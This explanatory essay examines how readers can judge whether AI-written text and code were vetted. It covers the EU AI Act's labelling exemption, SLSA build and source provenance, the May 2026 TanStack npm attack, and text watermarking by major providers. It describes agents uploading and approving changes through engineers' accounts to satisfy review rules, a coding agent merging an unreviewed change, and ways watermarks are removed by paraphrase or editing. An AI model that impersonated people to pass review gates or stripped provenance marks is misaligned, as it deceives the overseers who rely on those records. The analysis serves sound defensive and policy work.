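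These experiments test a choice between safety and cost, which is different from spotting a false footnote, and they cover only one company's models. They also compare teams of agents with a single agent, so they don't show how a human reviewer would have done. They do show that a team of agents can have an approval step with the power to block work and still have nobody looking after the result as a whole. Something similar may have happened between Deloitte and the governments that published its reports.

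An agent's review can be good evidence if somebody has measured how many of the author agent's errors it catches on this kind of work. Approvals from eight agents are poor evidence if each agent reviewed only an eighth of the document. In either case, a reader who sees a person's or an organisation's name on the document will probably assume that a human checked it, and the organisation should say so if no human did.

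### The European label and its exemption

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies to organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificial unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate duty requires the providers of AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

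The duty covers only some of the artifacts agents produce. It clearly covers a ministry's policy paper. It may well cover a consultancy's report on how hospitals use AI, though a publisher could argue about what counts as the public interest. It does not cover an ordinary commit, nor does it cover the email about the bathroom heater, because the company sent that to one customer and did not publish it.

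A publisher qualifies for the exemption only if a human has reviewed the agent's article and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Otherwise, the publisher must label the article. Because a company can hold that responsibility itself, readers won't necessarily find the name of anyone who has read the article.

The Act does not define how thorough the review must be, or list the records that would settle whether a review was sufficient. A publisher could argue that the head of department's ten minutes were enough because a person looked at the text and was free to reject it. A regulator could answer that a review doesn't count if it could not have found the likely errors.

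Two documents are meant to help. Independent experts drafted the first, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of June 2026. Its rules for organisations that publish AI-generated text include a commitment on human review and editorial control, along with others on disclosure and internal compliance. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, but the part for providers of AI systems states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 are meant to clarify the scope of the duties and address points that the code leaves out.

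Whatever form the paperwork takes, a publisher that wanted to show real vetting would need some evidence for each of the four conditions.

| Condition | A useful record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can find the errors | The reviewer's name, role and field | Whether the field covers every claim in the text |
| Has time | When the draft arrived, when the reviewer approved it, and how long it was | Whether the reviewer spent the time reading |
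| Sees the evidence | Which claims the reviewer compared with which sources | How careful the comparison was |
| Can refuse | Earlier drafts that the reviewer rejected or sent back | Whether the reviewer would do so under a deadline |

Such records are better evidence that a review was a sham than that it was diligent. An approval 40 seconds after a 40-page draft arrived is strong evidence that nobody read it. An approval two days later could mean that the reviewer spent the time working on the draft or that it sat in an inbox, as the longer waits in the data of Yu and colleagues suggest. A list of rejected drafts is stronger evidence of diligence, because a reviewer has to find something wrong to reject one.

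A critic of the exemption can argue that it removes the label where readers most need it. An anonymous website with no editor has to disclose that an agent wrote its article about vaccines, but a health ministry doesn't if an official has looked over the same article, even though readers are far more likely to act on what the ministry publishes. If the official only skimmed it, readers get neither a label nor a proper check, and they can't tell the article from one that a doctor wrote. The exemption also gives an organisation that would be embarrassed by the label a reason to do the least review that the regulator will accept, perhaps ten minutes of reading.

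The reply is that readers gain more from having someone answer for a text than from knowing how it was produced. A label applies to careful and careless articles alike, so it can't help readers choose between them. Once most organisations draft with AI, labels would be everywhere and as easy to ignore as cookie banners. An editor who is responsible for an article can correct it, and the publisher can lose money or its reputation if the article is wrong. The exemption gives organisations a reason to appoint such an editor. The experiments on developers give this argument some support. In two of them, the AI label had no detectable effect on participants' judgements, and in a third it made participants look for longer but not more closely. However, those participants were professionals reviewing code, and the Act is concerned with the public.

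The reply is convincing for texts that someone has vetted. For other texts, it works only if somebody notices the errors, as with liability for wrong advice. KPMG was clearly responsible for its report, yet the false case studies remained in it for months. The critic's point about the ministry therefore still holds, but an "AI-generated" label would be a weak remedy, since readers could not tell from it whether the official had checked the article's claims.

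A short statement of what people checked would help readers more than either the label or silence. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper about AI code reviewers, is an example. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the text. The acknowledgements disclose this and state that the three authors reviewed the analysis and the text and take full responsibility. They also specify that each author checked 30 of the 90 code changes in the study, and that AI models did all the classification for one of the research questions, where "no person checked these codes". Readers have only the authors' word for this, and one of the authors develops the software that the agent ran in. But readers know which results rest on a model's judgement alone, and can ask for the underlying data before using those results.

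## Signed build provenance for released software

Readers have to take a statement like the one by Shen and colleagues on trust, but software publishers can support some of their statements with better evidence. The service that builds a package from source code can record how it did so and sign the record, and the recipient's software can check the signature. Such a record is called provenance, and a signed statement about an artifact is called an attestation.

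### From source code to package

Most programs include packages that other people wrote. Developers download them from a registry, a public store for one programming language, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The file in the registry often differs from the source code that people review on GitHub. A build service takes one commit, follows the steps in the project's workflow file, and may translate, compress or combine the code before uploading the result.

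Anyone can read the source code of an open-source project, but users install the package, and a thief with a maintainer's password can upload a package that contains something else. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes a way to tie the two together. Publishing with provenance works like this:

1. While the build is running, GitHub issues it an identity token, a short signed message that names the repository and the workflow.
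2. The publishing tool creates a pair of keys for this release only. It sends the token and the public key to Sigstore, a public signing service.
3. Sigstore checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate, which states that the key belongs to this particular build job.
4. The tool signs a statement about the package and deletes the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signed statement in a public log, so that anyone can detect later changes to it.
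6. The tool sends the package and the statement to npm, which checks the signature and the certificate before accepting them.

Maintainers used to sign packages with keys they kept for years, and a thief who copied a key could sign anything. The new method leaves no lasting key to steal, but the identity token is worth stealing while the build runs.

### What one attestation contains

GitHub published the attestation for version 1.2.0 of a package called sigstore. These are its main fields in plain form:

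| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Package | sigstore, version 1.2.0 |
| Hash of the package file | 16bf7e5b59e4… |
| Builder | GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service |
| Repository and branch | sigstore/sigstore-js, main |
| Commit | 5b8c0801d1f5… |
| Workflow | release.yml |
| What started the build | A push, meaning that new commits arrived on the branch |
| Build number | 4503589496 |

npm has since adopted a newer version of the format. With this record, a user can find the exact commit behind a package and the steps that the build service followed. But no field shows who wrote the commit, whether that was a person or an agent, or whether anyone reviewed it.

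The designers of build provenance deliberately left people out of it. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), from an industry foundation for open-source security, explains that identifying people and judging their intent is a separate and complex problem. It advises registries to show users that a package has provenance without suggesting that the package is trustworthy. npm displays a badge next to the version number, and users may take it to mean more than that the package has provenance, as they do with GitHub's badge for signed commits.

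Most packages have no attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found one for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance for 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages, but it sampled only packages with regular releases. Attestations are therefore much more common among active projects than among the many that are rarely updated.

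### The build levels

An attestation is only as good as the service that makes it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public specification that grades how well a build service protects its builds and its records. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | The build service generates provenance, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
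| Build Level 2 | A hosted service generates the provenance and signs it | Changes to the package after the build |
| Build Level 3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps its signing secrets away from the steps that the project defines | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 is useful against impostors because someone who uploads a fake copy of a package cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository. But it does not address hostile code that gets into the real project's build.

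### The TanStack packages

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. One of them has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, and all of them had valid attestations.

The attacker began with a pull request. One of TanStack's workflows ran the code in pull requests before anyone had approved it, and shared a cache of downloaded files with the workflow that makes releases. The attacker's code left tampered files in the cache. Nearly eight hours later, a legitimate change to the main branch started the release workflow, which loaded the tampered files. The hostile code then read the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages, even though TanStack's tests failed and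 the workflow skipped its own publishing step.

According to the SLSA project's account of the attack, the attestations were accurate. They named GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and the release workflow on the main branch, and a run of that workflow did produce the packages. A user who followed the links would have found TanStack's own source code, because the malware came from the cache.

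Reports of the attack often gave the wrong SLSA level. On the same day, Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the security company that detected the attack, described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Snyk also put them at Level 3. But the level depends on how the build service works, so a valid signature doesn't establish it. According to the SLSA project, npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. A Level 3 service must prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, keep signing secrets out of reach of the build steps, and stop one build from affecting the next. The attack depended on violating all three requirements, so a service that met them would have blocked this route.

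The correction matters because, if the packages had really had Level 3 provenance, the attack would be evidence that SLSA's strongest build protections had failed. In fact, it exploited a weakness that Level 2 is known to leave open. The SLSA project has an obvious interest in defending its framework, but anyone can compare the steps of the attack with the published requirements. (The account carries a note that its writers had help from Claude. It does not mention who checked the result.)

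At Level 3, users still have to trust the build service, instead of every developer who can influence the project's build, as at Level 2. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow rather than writing their own, and whoever controls that workflow could misuse it.

GitHub has since made this attack harder. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with others, and made its standard download step refuse code from outside pull requests in the riskiest situations, unless a project opts out.

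### Evidence and policy

Provenance records what happened during a build. To decide whether that was good enough, whoever installs the package needs a policy, or a rule about which evidence to accept. A policy might accept a TanStack package only if GitHub's build service made it from TanStack's repository, using the release workflow on the main branch. The malicious packages would have met those conditions. Snyk advised projects to restrict publishing to a named workflow and branch, which is sensible in general but would not have stopped these packages either.

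A different rule, requiring releases to come from successful workflow runs, could have caught the malicious packages. Both runs that published them ended in failure, which doesn't normally happen with a successful release. The SLSA project points out that standard tools for verifying provenance don't check the outcome of the run, and that an alert when a failed run publishes a package could have shortened the exposure by hours. But an attacker who let the tests pass would have avoided the alert.

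Policies can also reject good packages. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks a release if the package's earlier releases came with stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the 1,000 most popular npm packages and found that 16 would not install. In 14 cases the cause was semver 6.3.1, a security fix that maintainers had published by hand for users of an older version. The records correctly showed that the fix had not come through the usual workflow, but a release by someone with a stolen password would have had the same records, so the setting blocked the fix.

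The setting can detect missing evidence only if earlier releases had some, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's count of npm malware. It would also miss an attack like the one on TanStack, in which the attacker controls the project's own workflow and the malicious release gets the usual evidence automatically.

### When an agent makes an authorised change

Suppose a company publishes a package that reads dates from spreadsheets, and a coding agent maintains it with permission to merge its own changes. For version 3.1, the agent rewrites the code for leap years, and two engineers read the change, correct it and approve it. For version 3.2, the agent changes how the package interprets two-digit years. The tests pass, the agent merges the change, and the release workflow publishes it. Nobody has read the new code, and the package now reads birth dates in 1931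 as dates in 2031.

Both versions get valid attestations:

| | Version 3.1, reviewed | Version 3.2, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Builder, repository, branch and workflow | As usual | The same |
| Commit, file hash and build number | Specific to 3.1 | Specific to 3.2 |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Result of the run | Success | Success |

The values that differ between these versions would differ between any two releases. No rule based on build provenance could tell these versions apart, because the unread change followed the company's normal process. The TanStack attack left a failed run behind, but here nothing went wrong with the build.

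Moving to Level 3 would not help either. It would give users stronger grounds for believing that version 3.2 is a faithful build of its source, but the mistake is in the source. Build provenance can strongly support the origin premise in the inference from a name to trust without adding any support for the vetting premise.

npm does offer a way to involve a person. Since May 2026, projects have been able to turn on staged publishing, which holds back a new version until someone approves it with a second login factor. This would have kept the TanStack attacker's packages out of the registry unless a maintainer had approved them. It would also stop the date package's agent from releasing version 3.2 alone, provided that the agent had no access to the second factor. But an engineer can approve the release from a phone without opening the code.

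Santos-Grueiro reports that newer versions of pnpm rank staged publishing above every other kind of evidence. That makes sense for spotting stolen credentials, because a thief would also need the second factor. The high rank does not mean that anyone reviewed the release carefully.

### What the Source Track adds

SLSA used to combine requirements for builds and source code in a single set of levels. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate Source Track. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

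| Level | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| Source Level 1 | Keep the code in a version control system such as Git |
| Source Level 2 | Preserve the history and have the hosting platform record who made each change, when, and under which controls |
| Source Level 3 | Have the platform continuously enforce the organisation's chosen rules for a branch |
| Source Level 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches |

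Only Level 4 requires review. An organisation can reach Level 3 by enforcing a rule that all changes pass the tests, and version 3.2 of the date package would satisfy that rule.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Either one trusted person must upload each change and another must review it, or two trusted people must review it. A coding agent working under its own account isn't a trusted person, so its changes need two human reviewers. Of versions 3.1 and 3.2, only 3.1 meets this requirement.

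Two kinds of source attestation could show users that difference. One is a code review attestation, which records the basic facts of any review of a change. The other is a summary from the hosting platform that gives the source level a commit has reached. A user's software could require one of these along with the build provenance, and so refuse version 3.2.

These records are accurate only if each account is used by the person it names. If an agent uploads a change through an engineer's account, the platform records the engineer as the uploader, and approval from one colleague appears to meet the requirement for two people. If the colleague also lets an agent approve the change, it can pass without any human involvement. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studies this problem at a fintech startup, where agents acted through people's accounts in a private repository and the company used its review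 gate as evidence of compliance. It also notes that GitHub's reviewing agent can approve changes, while the agents Anthropic uses to review its own code comment on nearly every pull request but do not approve them.

SLSA also lets an organisation make exceptions, including permanent ones, for "trusted robots" to merge changes without review by two people. Its examples are a bot that moves code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes routine updates to the packages a project uses. A trusted robot has to work in explicitly defined contexts, and its identity and code must be protected from influence by any single party. It is debatable whether a general coding agent could qualify, because even if its own code is well protected, anyone who writes a bug report that it reads can influence what it does. If the company granted its agent such an exception, version 3.2 might be compatible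 with Level 4 after all, and a careful user would have to look up the exception.

Even a genuine SLSA Level 4 record does not show that a change was adequately vetted. The platform must show reviewers a readable version of the change, and reviewers should consider its security. SLSA does not set a minimum review time or require reviewers to know the subject. Two engineers who approve the two-digit years without thinking about birth dates would satisfy the rule.

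Very few projects seem to produce source attestations. The SLSA project describes its own tool for creating them as a proof of concept. In July 2026, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 18 GitHub stars for the tool and no packages or repositories that depended on it. Companies may use it privately or have built their own tools, so the true number of users is unknown. But anyone who accepted only packages with proof of human review today would probably have to give up most of the software they rely on.

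One reason may be that the format is unfinished. SLSA leaves each hosting platform to design its own detailed source attestations, so software that can read one platform's review records may not be able to read another's. The summary has a standard format, but its list of permitted values ends at Source Level 3, apparently by oversight, and only Level 4 requires review. Organisations can add their own properties, such as one reporting that two people reviewed a change, but they also decide what each property means.

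Build provenance has also had adoption problems. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024) examined 1,523 SLSA-related issues from 233 GitHub repositories and found that the main complaints were complex implementation and unclear communication. Recording review adds to the work because a project must first have enough reviewers. A volunteer who maintains a package alone cannot reach Source Level 4, however carefully they read their agent's code.

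### Verification summaries

A large program can depend on hundreds of packages, and few organisations have time to evaluate all the attestations for each. Under SLSA, a verifier can examine the evidence for them and sign a short statement of the result, called a verification summary. The SLSA specification requires the summary to record the package, the verifier, the time, the policy, whether the package passed and which levels it reached. The summary can also show how many of the package's dependencies are at each level. In one example, a package at Build Level 3 has 13 dependencies, of which five are at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1.

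A summary also lets a verifier confirm that a package meets a standard without publishing details the supplier may want to keep secret, such as its build process or the existence of an unannounced security fix. The summary does not have to list the attestations that the verifier examined.

The consumer has to trust that the verifier examined the evidence and applied the policy correctly. SLSA requires consumers to accept a summary only if they recognise the verifier and signer as a valid combination, since otherwise anybody could sign a summary in a respected verifier's name. This check confirms who issued the summary, but not whether the verifier did the work. A consumer who cannot see the underlying attestations is therefore relying on the verifier's name.

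The summary has one advantage over a letterhead because it must point to the policy. A consumer can find out whether "passed" meant that two people reviewed the source or only that a Level 3 service built the package. Version 3.2 of the date package would pass the second kind of policy. Someone has to read the policy to learn that it doesn't require source review, but only once for all the packages the verifier checks under it.

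### Independent rebuilders

Consumers can also look for someone who has repeated the build. An independent rebuilder builds the same source code on separate machines, then compares the result with the package in the registry or offers its own copy to users. A clean rebuild of TanStack's source would have had no access to the poisoned cache, so the result would not have matched the malicious packages, and users who took the rebuilder's copy would have avoided the malware.

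The comparison works best if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Many builds are not reproducible. For example, a package can include the time it was built, which makes two legitimate builds differ. *No Snake Oil* (2026) describes earlier research in which timestamps were the main reason that rebuilt PyPI packages failed to match byte for byte. It also cites a finding that PyPI packages often differ from their source repositories, and that these differences are not necessarily malicious, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate rather than proof of an attack.

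A rebuilder also needs to know which commit, tools and commands produced a package. Solarin and colleagues studied 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries. Their software tried to work out these details for each package using only public information, and then rebuilt it. They counted a rebuild as a match if it was identical to the published package, had the same contents apart from details such as timestamps, or differed only in parts that do not run, such as documentation.

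Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. Those figures leave out builds that never finished, and Solarin and colleagues had already excluded packages without a link to a public repository. Depending on the registry, 14.7% to 42.4% of packages had no valid link. The biggest obstacle was finding the right commit. Attestations helped because they name the commit, but most of the benefit came from the better habits of the projects that publish them. The researchers' system verified about twice as many packages as Google's OSS Rebuild, a similar service that concentrates on popular packages and uses human help when automation fails.

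How consumers use a rebuild determines what they must trust. If they install the rebuilder's copy, they rely on the rebuilder's machines and honesty instead of the original publisher's build. If they instead install the original only after several rebuilders have reproduced it, they need just one rebuilder to be honest and competent, as long as that one can raise an objection. But the rebuilders must also use independent tools. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) warns that rebuilders who all use the same compromised compiler can reproduce the same malicious package. Some developers try to reduce this risk by building compilers from as little existing binary code as possible.

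Rebuilders don't check the source code for errors. If ten of them rebuilt version 3.2 of the date package, all ten would get the same file as the company, and that file would still put people's births in 2031.

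## Watermarks in generated text

Build provenance has no field for whether a person or an agent wrote the source code. For prose, the companies that run language models have started to mark a model's output with a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in its choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but software with the right key can detect it. The pattern is in the words themselves, so it remains when someone copies a paragraph from a report into an email.

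### How the pattern gets into the words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability, and a random number determines which one it picks. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and it rarely matters which.

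A watermark changes where the randomness comes from:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to get a number called the seed.
2. The seed gives each candidate token a score. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same scores.
3. The software chooses the next token in a way that leans towards high scores.
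4. Later, a detector with the key works out the scores again for a finished passage and tests whether they are higher than chance would explain.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to follow. At each position, the software uses the seed to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely.

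Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the software triples the weight of green tokens. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, and only "overcast" is green, the chance of "overcast" rises to 75%. When the preceding word is different, "grey" may be green instead, so a reader won't notice that either word is favored.

A writer who doesn't know the lists will pick green tokens about half the time, so the expected number of green tokens in a passage of T tokens is T/2, with a standard deviation of (√T)/2. If the detector counts G green tokens, the z-score is (G − T/2) ÷ ((√T)/2), the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected count. For 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so a count of 130 gives a z-score of 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.24. An unmarked passage would reach that count by chance about once in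 75,000 times.

The same 65% share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a shorter passage:

| Tokens | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z-score | Chance of this without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 26 | 1.90 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion |

The last column is easy to misread as the chance that a person wrote the passage, which also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a magazine tests 1,000 articles with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 of the articles are marked, the detector flags 80 of them and nine others. If only ten are marked, it flags eight of them and about ten others, so most of the writers whose articles it flags did not use marked text.

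### Choosing words by tournament

Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. It uses a key and a seed in the same way but picks the next word by a knockout tournament, which is outlined in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026).

For example, the software might draw four candidates from the model's own probabilities: "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp". The seed gives each word a score of 0 or 1 for the first round. Only "overcast" gets a 1, so it beats the first "grey". The second "grey" and "damp" tie at 0, so the winner is picked at random, and "damp" advances. The words then get new scores for the final. "Overcast" gets a 1 again and "damp" gets a 0, so the model writes "overcast".

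The knockout has 30 rounds by default. Actually running them all would take more than a billion draws, so the software calculates the outcome directly. To test a passage, the detector averages the scores of its words over all the rounds. The average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

The tournament distorts the model's choices less than giving green tokens more weight does. If two candidates have chances of 90% and 10%, tripling the weight of green tokens would leave the first at about 88% on average over all possible keys, while a tournament would leave it at exactly 90%. Google also tried the method on about 20 million live answers from its Gemini chatbot, and the share that users marked with a thumbs-up changed by only 0.01%, according to Hamamoto.

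Some watermarks also make answers repeat. If the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer twice. OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves part of each choice to chance. Its designers use entropy, a measure of how open a choice is, to set how much. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, quotes an example from Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper. Half the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and "cold" a 30% chance, and the other half reverse those odds. Averaged over all the keys, the two words are equally likely, and with any one key the model can still write either.

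### Short, edited and predictable text

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own tests of a detector set at a level meant to flag 1% of unmarked passages. On texts about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages.

Editing can make a watermark much harder to detect. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter.

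The way the seed is computed helps explain this steep fall. If the seed depends on the four preceding tokens, the detector can recover the right score for a token only when that token and the four before it are all unchanged. After random changes to 10% of the tokens, this holds for 0.9⁵ = 59% of positions. After changes to 25%, it holds for 24%. In the 400-token example from the table, the z-score would drop from 6.0 to about 3.5 with 10% of tokens changed and to about 1.4 with 25% changed, which is too low to flag even at a 1% false-positive rate. If the seed depended on only one token, the watermark would survive editing better, but outsiders could work out the pattern more easily.

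A complete paraphrase damages a watermark even more. Hamamoto cites a benchmark, *Mark My Words*, in which a paraphrase by the old model GPT-3.5 removed the mark more than 60% of the time, even with the best scheme tested. In the same benchmark, 50 to 60 tokens were enough to detect the strongest green-list scheme. OpenAI's detector misses a fifth of passages several times that length, but the comparison is not quite fair. A scheme that biases the model's word choices more strongly can be detected in less text, and a company selling a chatbot has a reason to keep that bias weak.

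Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a much stricter setting than OpenAI's. Because results vary greatly with the length and subject of the text, ranking the two detectors would require testing both on the same passages.

The third weakness is predictable text. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which the only right answer is "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. In the green-list example, if the right word is red and has a 99% chance, tripling the weight of every green word lowers that chance only to 97%. Mathematics, lists of names and most code consist largely of such positions, which add almost nothing to the count. OpenAI found detection "substantially lower" where the choice of words was less flexible.

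Repetitive text can also produce false alarms. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* mentions boilerplate code and configuration files. If a file repeats one line 40 times, the same pairs of tokens come up green every time, and a naive detector counts a single coincidence as 40. Counting each repeated pair only once avoids most of this but leaves even less text to test.

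InfoQ describes a free watermark-removal tool that collected thousands of GitHub stars in less than a day, and Hamamoto cites a proof that, under natural assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attack. An organisation's agents seldom have a reason to remove a watermark, but their ordinary work can remove it anyway. If one agent drafts a report and a second agent, running on another company's model, condenses it, most of the first model's watermark is lost. If the second model doesn't add its own, the final report has almost no watermark.

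### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have deployed

In its post of 14 August 2026, Anthropic describes its watermark, which applies worldwide, as a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers all text from supported models in the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. It also covers Claude models offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supported models now include many from before August, but six of the older ones may not produce a reliable mark if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words.

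OpenAI followed on 5 October with a narrower plan, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". The company said it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for eligible users in the European Union over the following weeks. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. A month later, Hamamoto could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

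Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Information Age reports that the company watermarks most of the text its AI generates. Google has also released the method as open-source software. According to Hamamoto, Google warns in its developer documentation that the watermark is less effective on factual answers, weakens after thorough rewriting or translation, and is not designed to directly stop a determined adversary.

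| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | All Claude products and the API, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API by choice | Gemini |
| Code | Covered, but with a negligible mark in the code itself; comments offer more choice of words | Covered in the EU plan, with weaker detection where few words fit | The method can mark code, with the same weakness |
| Who can run the detector | Approved organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Developers can run the open-source detector on text marked with their own key |

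Bonk (2026) reports in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI's plan covers code as well as text. Coverage matters less for code than for prose, because a program that has to work leaves few free choices. Ghaleb's results suggest that a maintainer who wants to know whether an agent wrote a pull request would learn more from the wording of its description.

Whether a document has a watermark also depends on the organisation's AI supplier. If the heater company built its invoice agent on a current Claude model, every long email the agent sends has a watermark that the customer can't see, but none does if the company used OpenAI's API and kept the default setting.

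Customers can't check text for a watermark either. Anthropic's public tool, described in *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads only the signed metadata attached to a file and does not test text. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. This concern has some merit, since a false positive could badly harm a student or job applicant, but the readers who receive most of the marked text still can't run the test. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of methods in 2022 and later left OpenAI, was "disappointed" at the lack of effective tools for the public, according to Byrne (2026) in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*.

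Even with wider access, Anthropic's detector couldn't find Google's mark, because each company has its own key. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that all run the same freely available model and each mark its output with a different key. To check a suspicious post, a reader would have to query a hundred detectors. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) proposes a single public service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector. The companies would have to agree to this, and the service couldn't identify text from unmarked models that people run on their own computers.

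### The duty in Article 50(2)

The companies are doing this now because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe watermarks, so a provider could rely on signed metadata or stored logs instead. According to Hamamoto, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

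The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the EU market before that date four more months to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and says the transition ended on 2 December 2026. Hamamoto gives the same date, and Anthropic confirms that its older models had a transition period. The duty now covers both old and new systems.

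Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that only assists a writer, and Puccetti points out that the Act doesn't define assistance. Search Engine Journal reports that the Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, doesn't require a watermark on free-form text of fewer than 200 tokens. The email about the bathroom heater would fall under that limit, as would nearly every ticket and commit message. The limit makes technical sense because a detector could do little with such a short text, but a single sentence is enough to tell a customer that a heater is safe.

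The exemption for reviewed text applies only to the publisher's visible label. The watermark stays in the text either way, so a ministry's policy paper may lawfully carry no label and still contain a watermark that a detector can find.

### What a recipient can infer from a mark

Suppose a client receives a 40-page market report under a consultancy's name, runs it through a detector, and finds Claude's watermark. The client has good evidence that Claude was involved in the wording. Anthropic claims no more than this for a positive result, and says the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

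A watermark does not support the origin premise, that the report really comes from the consultancy. The key belongs to Anthropic, and the mark contains nothing that could identify a user or an organisation. A fraudster who wrote a fake report with Claude would produce the same kind of mark as the consultancy's own staff. Outsiders who learn to imitate a provider's watermark can even make text falsely appear to come from its model. A mark can, however, be evidence against a claim by the issuer. If the consultancy had promised that its analysts wrote every word, a mark would give the client reason to question that promise.

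The watermark is no evidence of whether anyone vetted the text either, because the software adds it while the model is writing, before anyone could have reviewed the result. There may be a faint connection when text is heavily edited. Replacing a quarter of the words usually destroys the mark, so a very strong mark suggests that nobody rewrote the text. But a pharmacist can check every dose in a leaflet, find them all correct and leave the mark intact, while a careless assistant can remove it with a paraphrasing tool without checking anything.

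A watermark is poor evidence of whether vetting caught the errors that matter, because it is weakest in the words where those errors tend to be. It depends on choices between words such as "overcast" and "grey", and names, dates and figures offer few such choices. Someone could correct every wrong number in a market report, or insert a dozen false ones, without noticeably lowering the z-score used to detect the watermark.

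Readers may wrongly infer from a watermark that nobody has vetted the text. For example, a doctor might write a vaccination guide in Polish, have Claude translate it into English, and then check the translation line by line with a colleague. The guide would have a full-strength watermark because Claude chose every English word. A hospital that rejected watermarked documents as unvetted would discard one of the better-checked texts it receives. In 2024, OpenAI raised a related concern that watermarks could stigmatise people who use a model to help them write in a second language.

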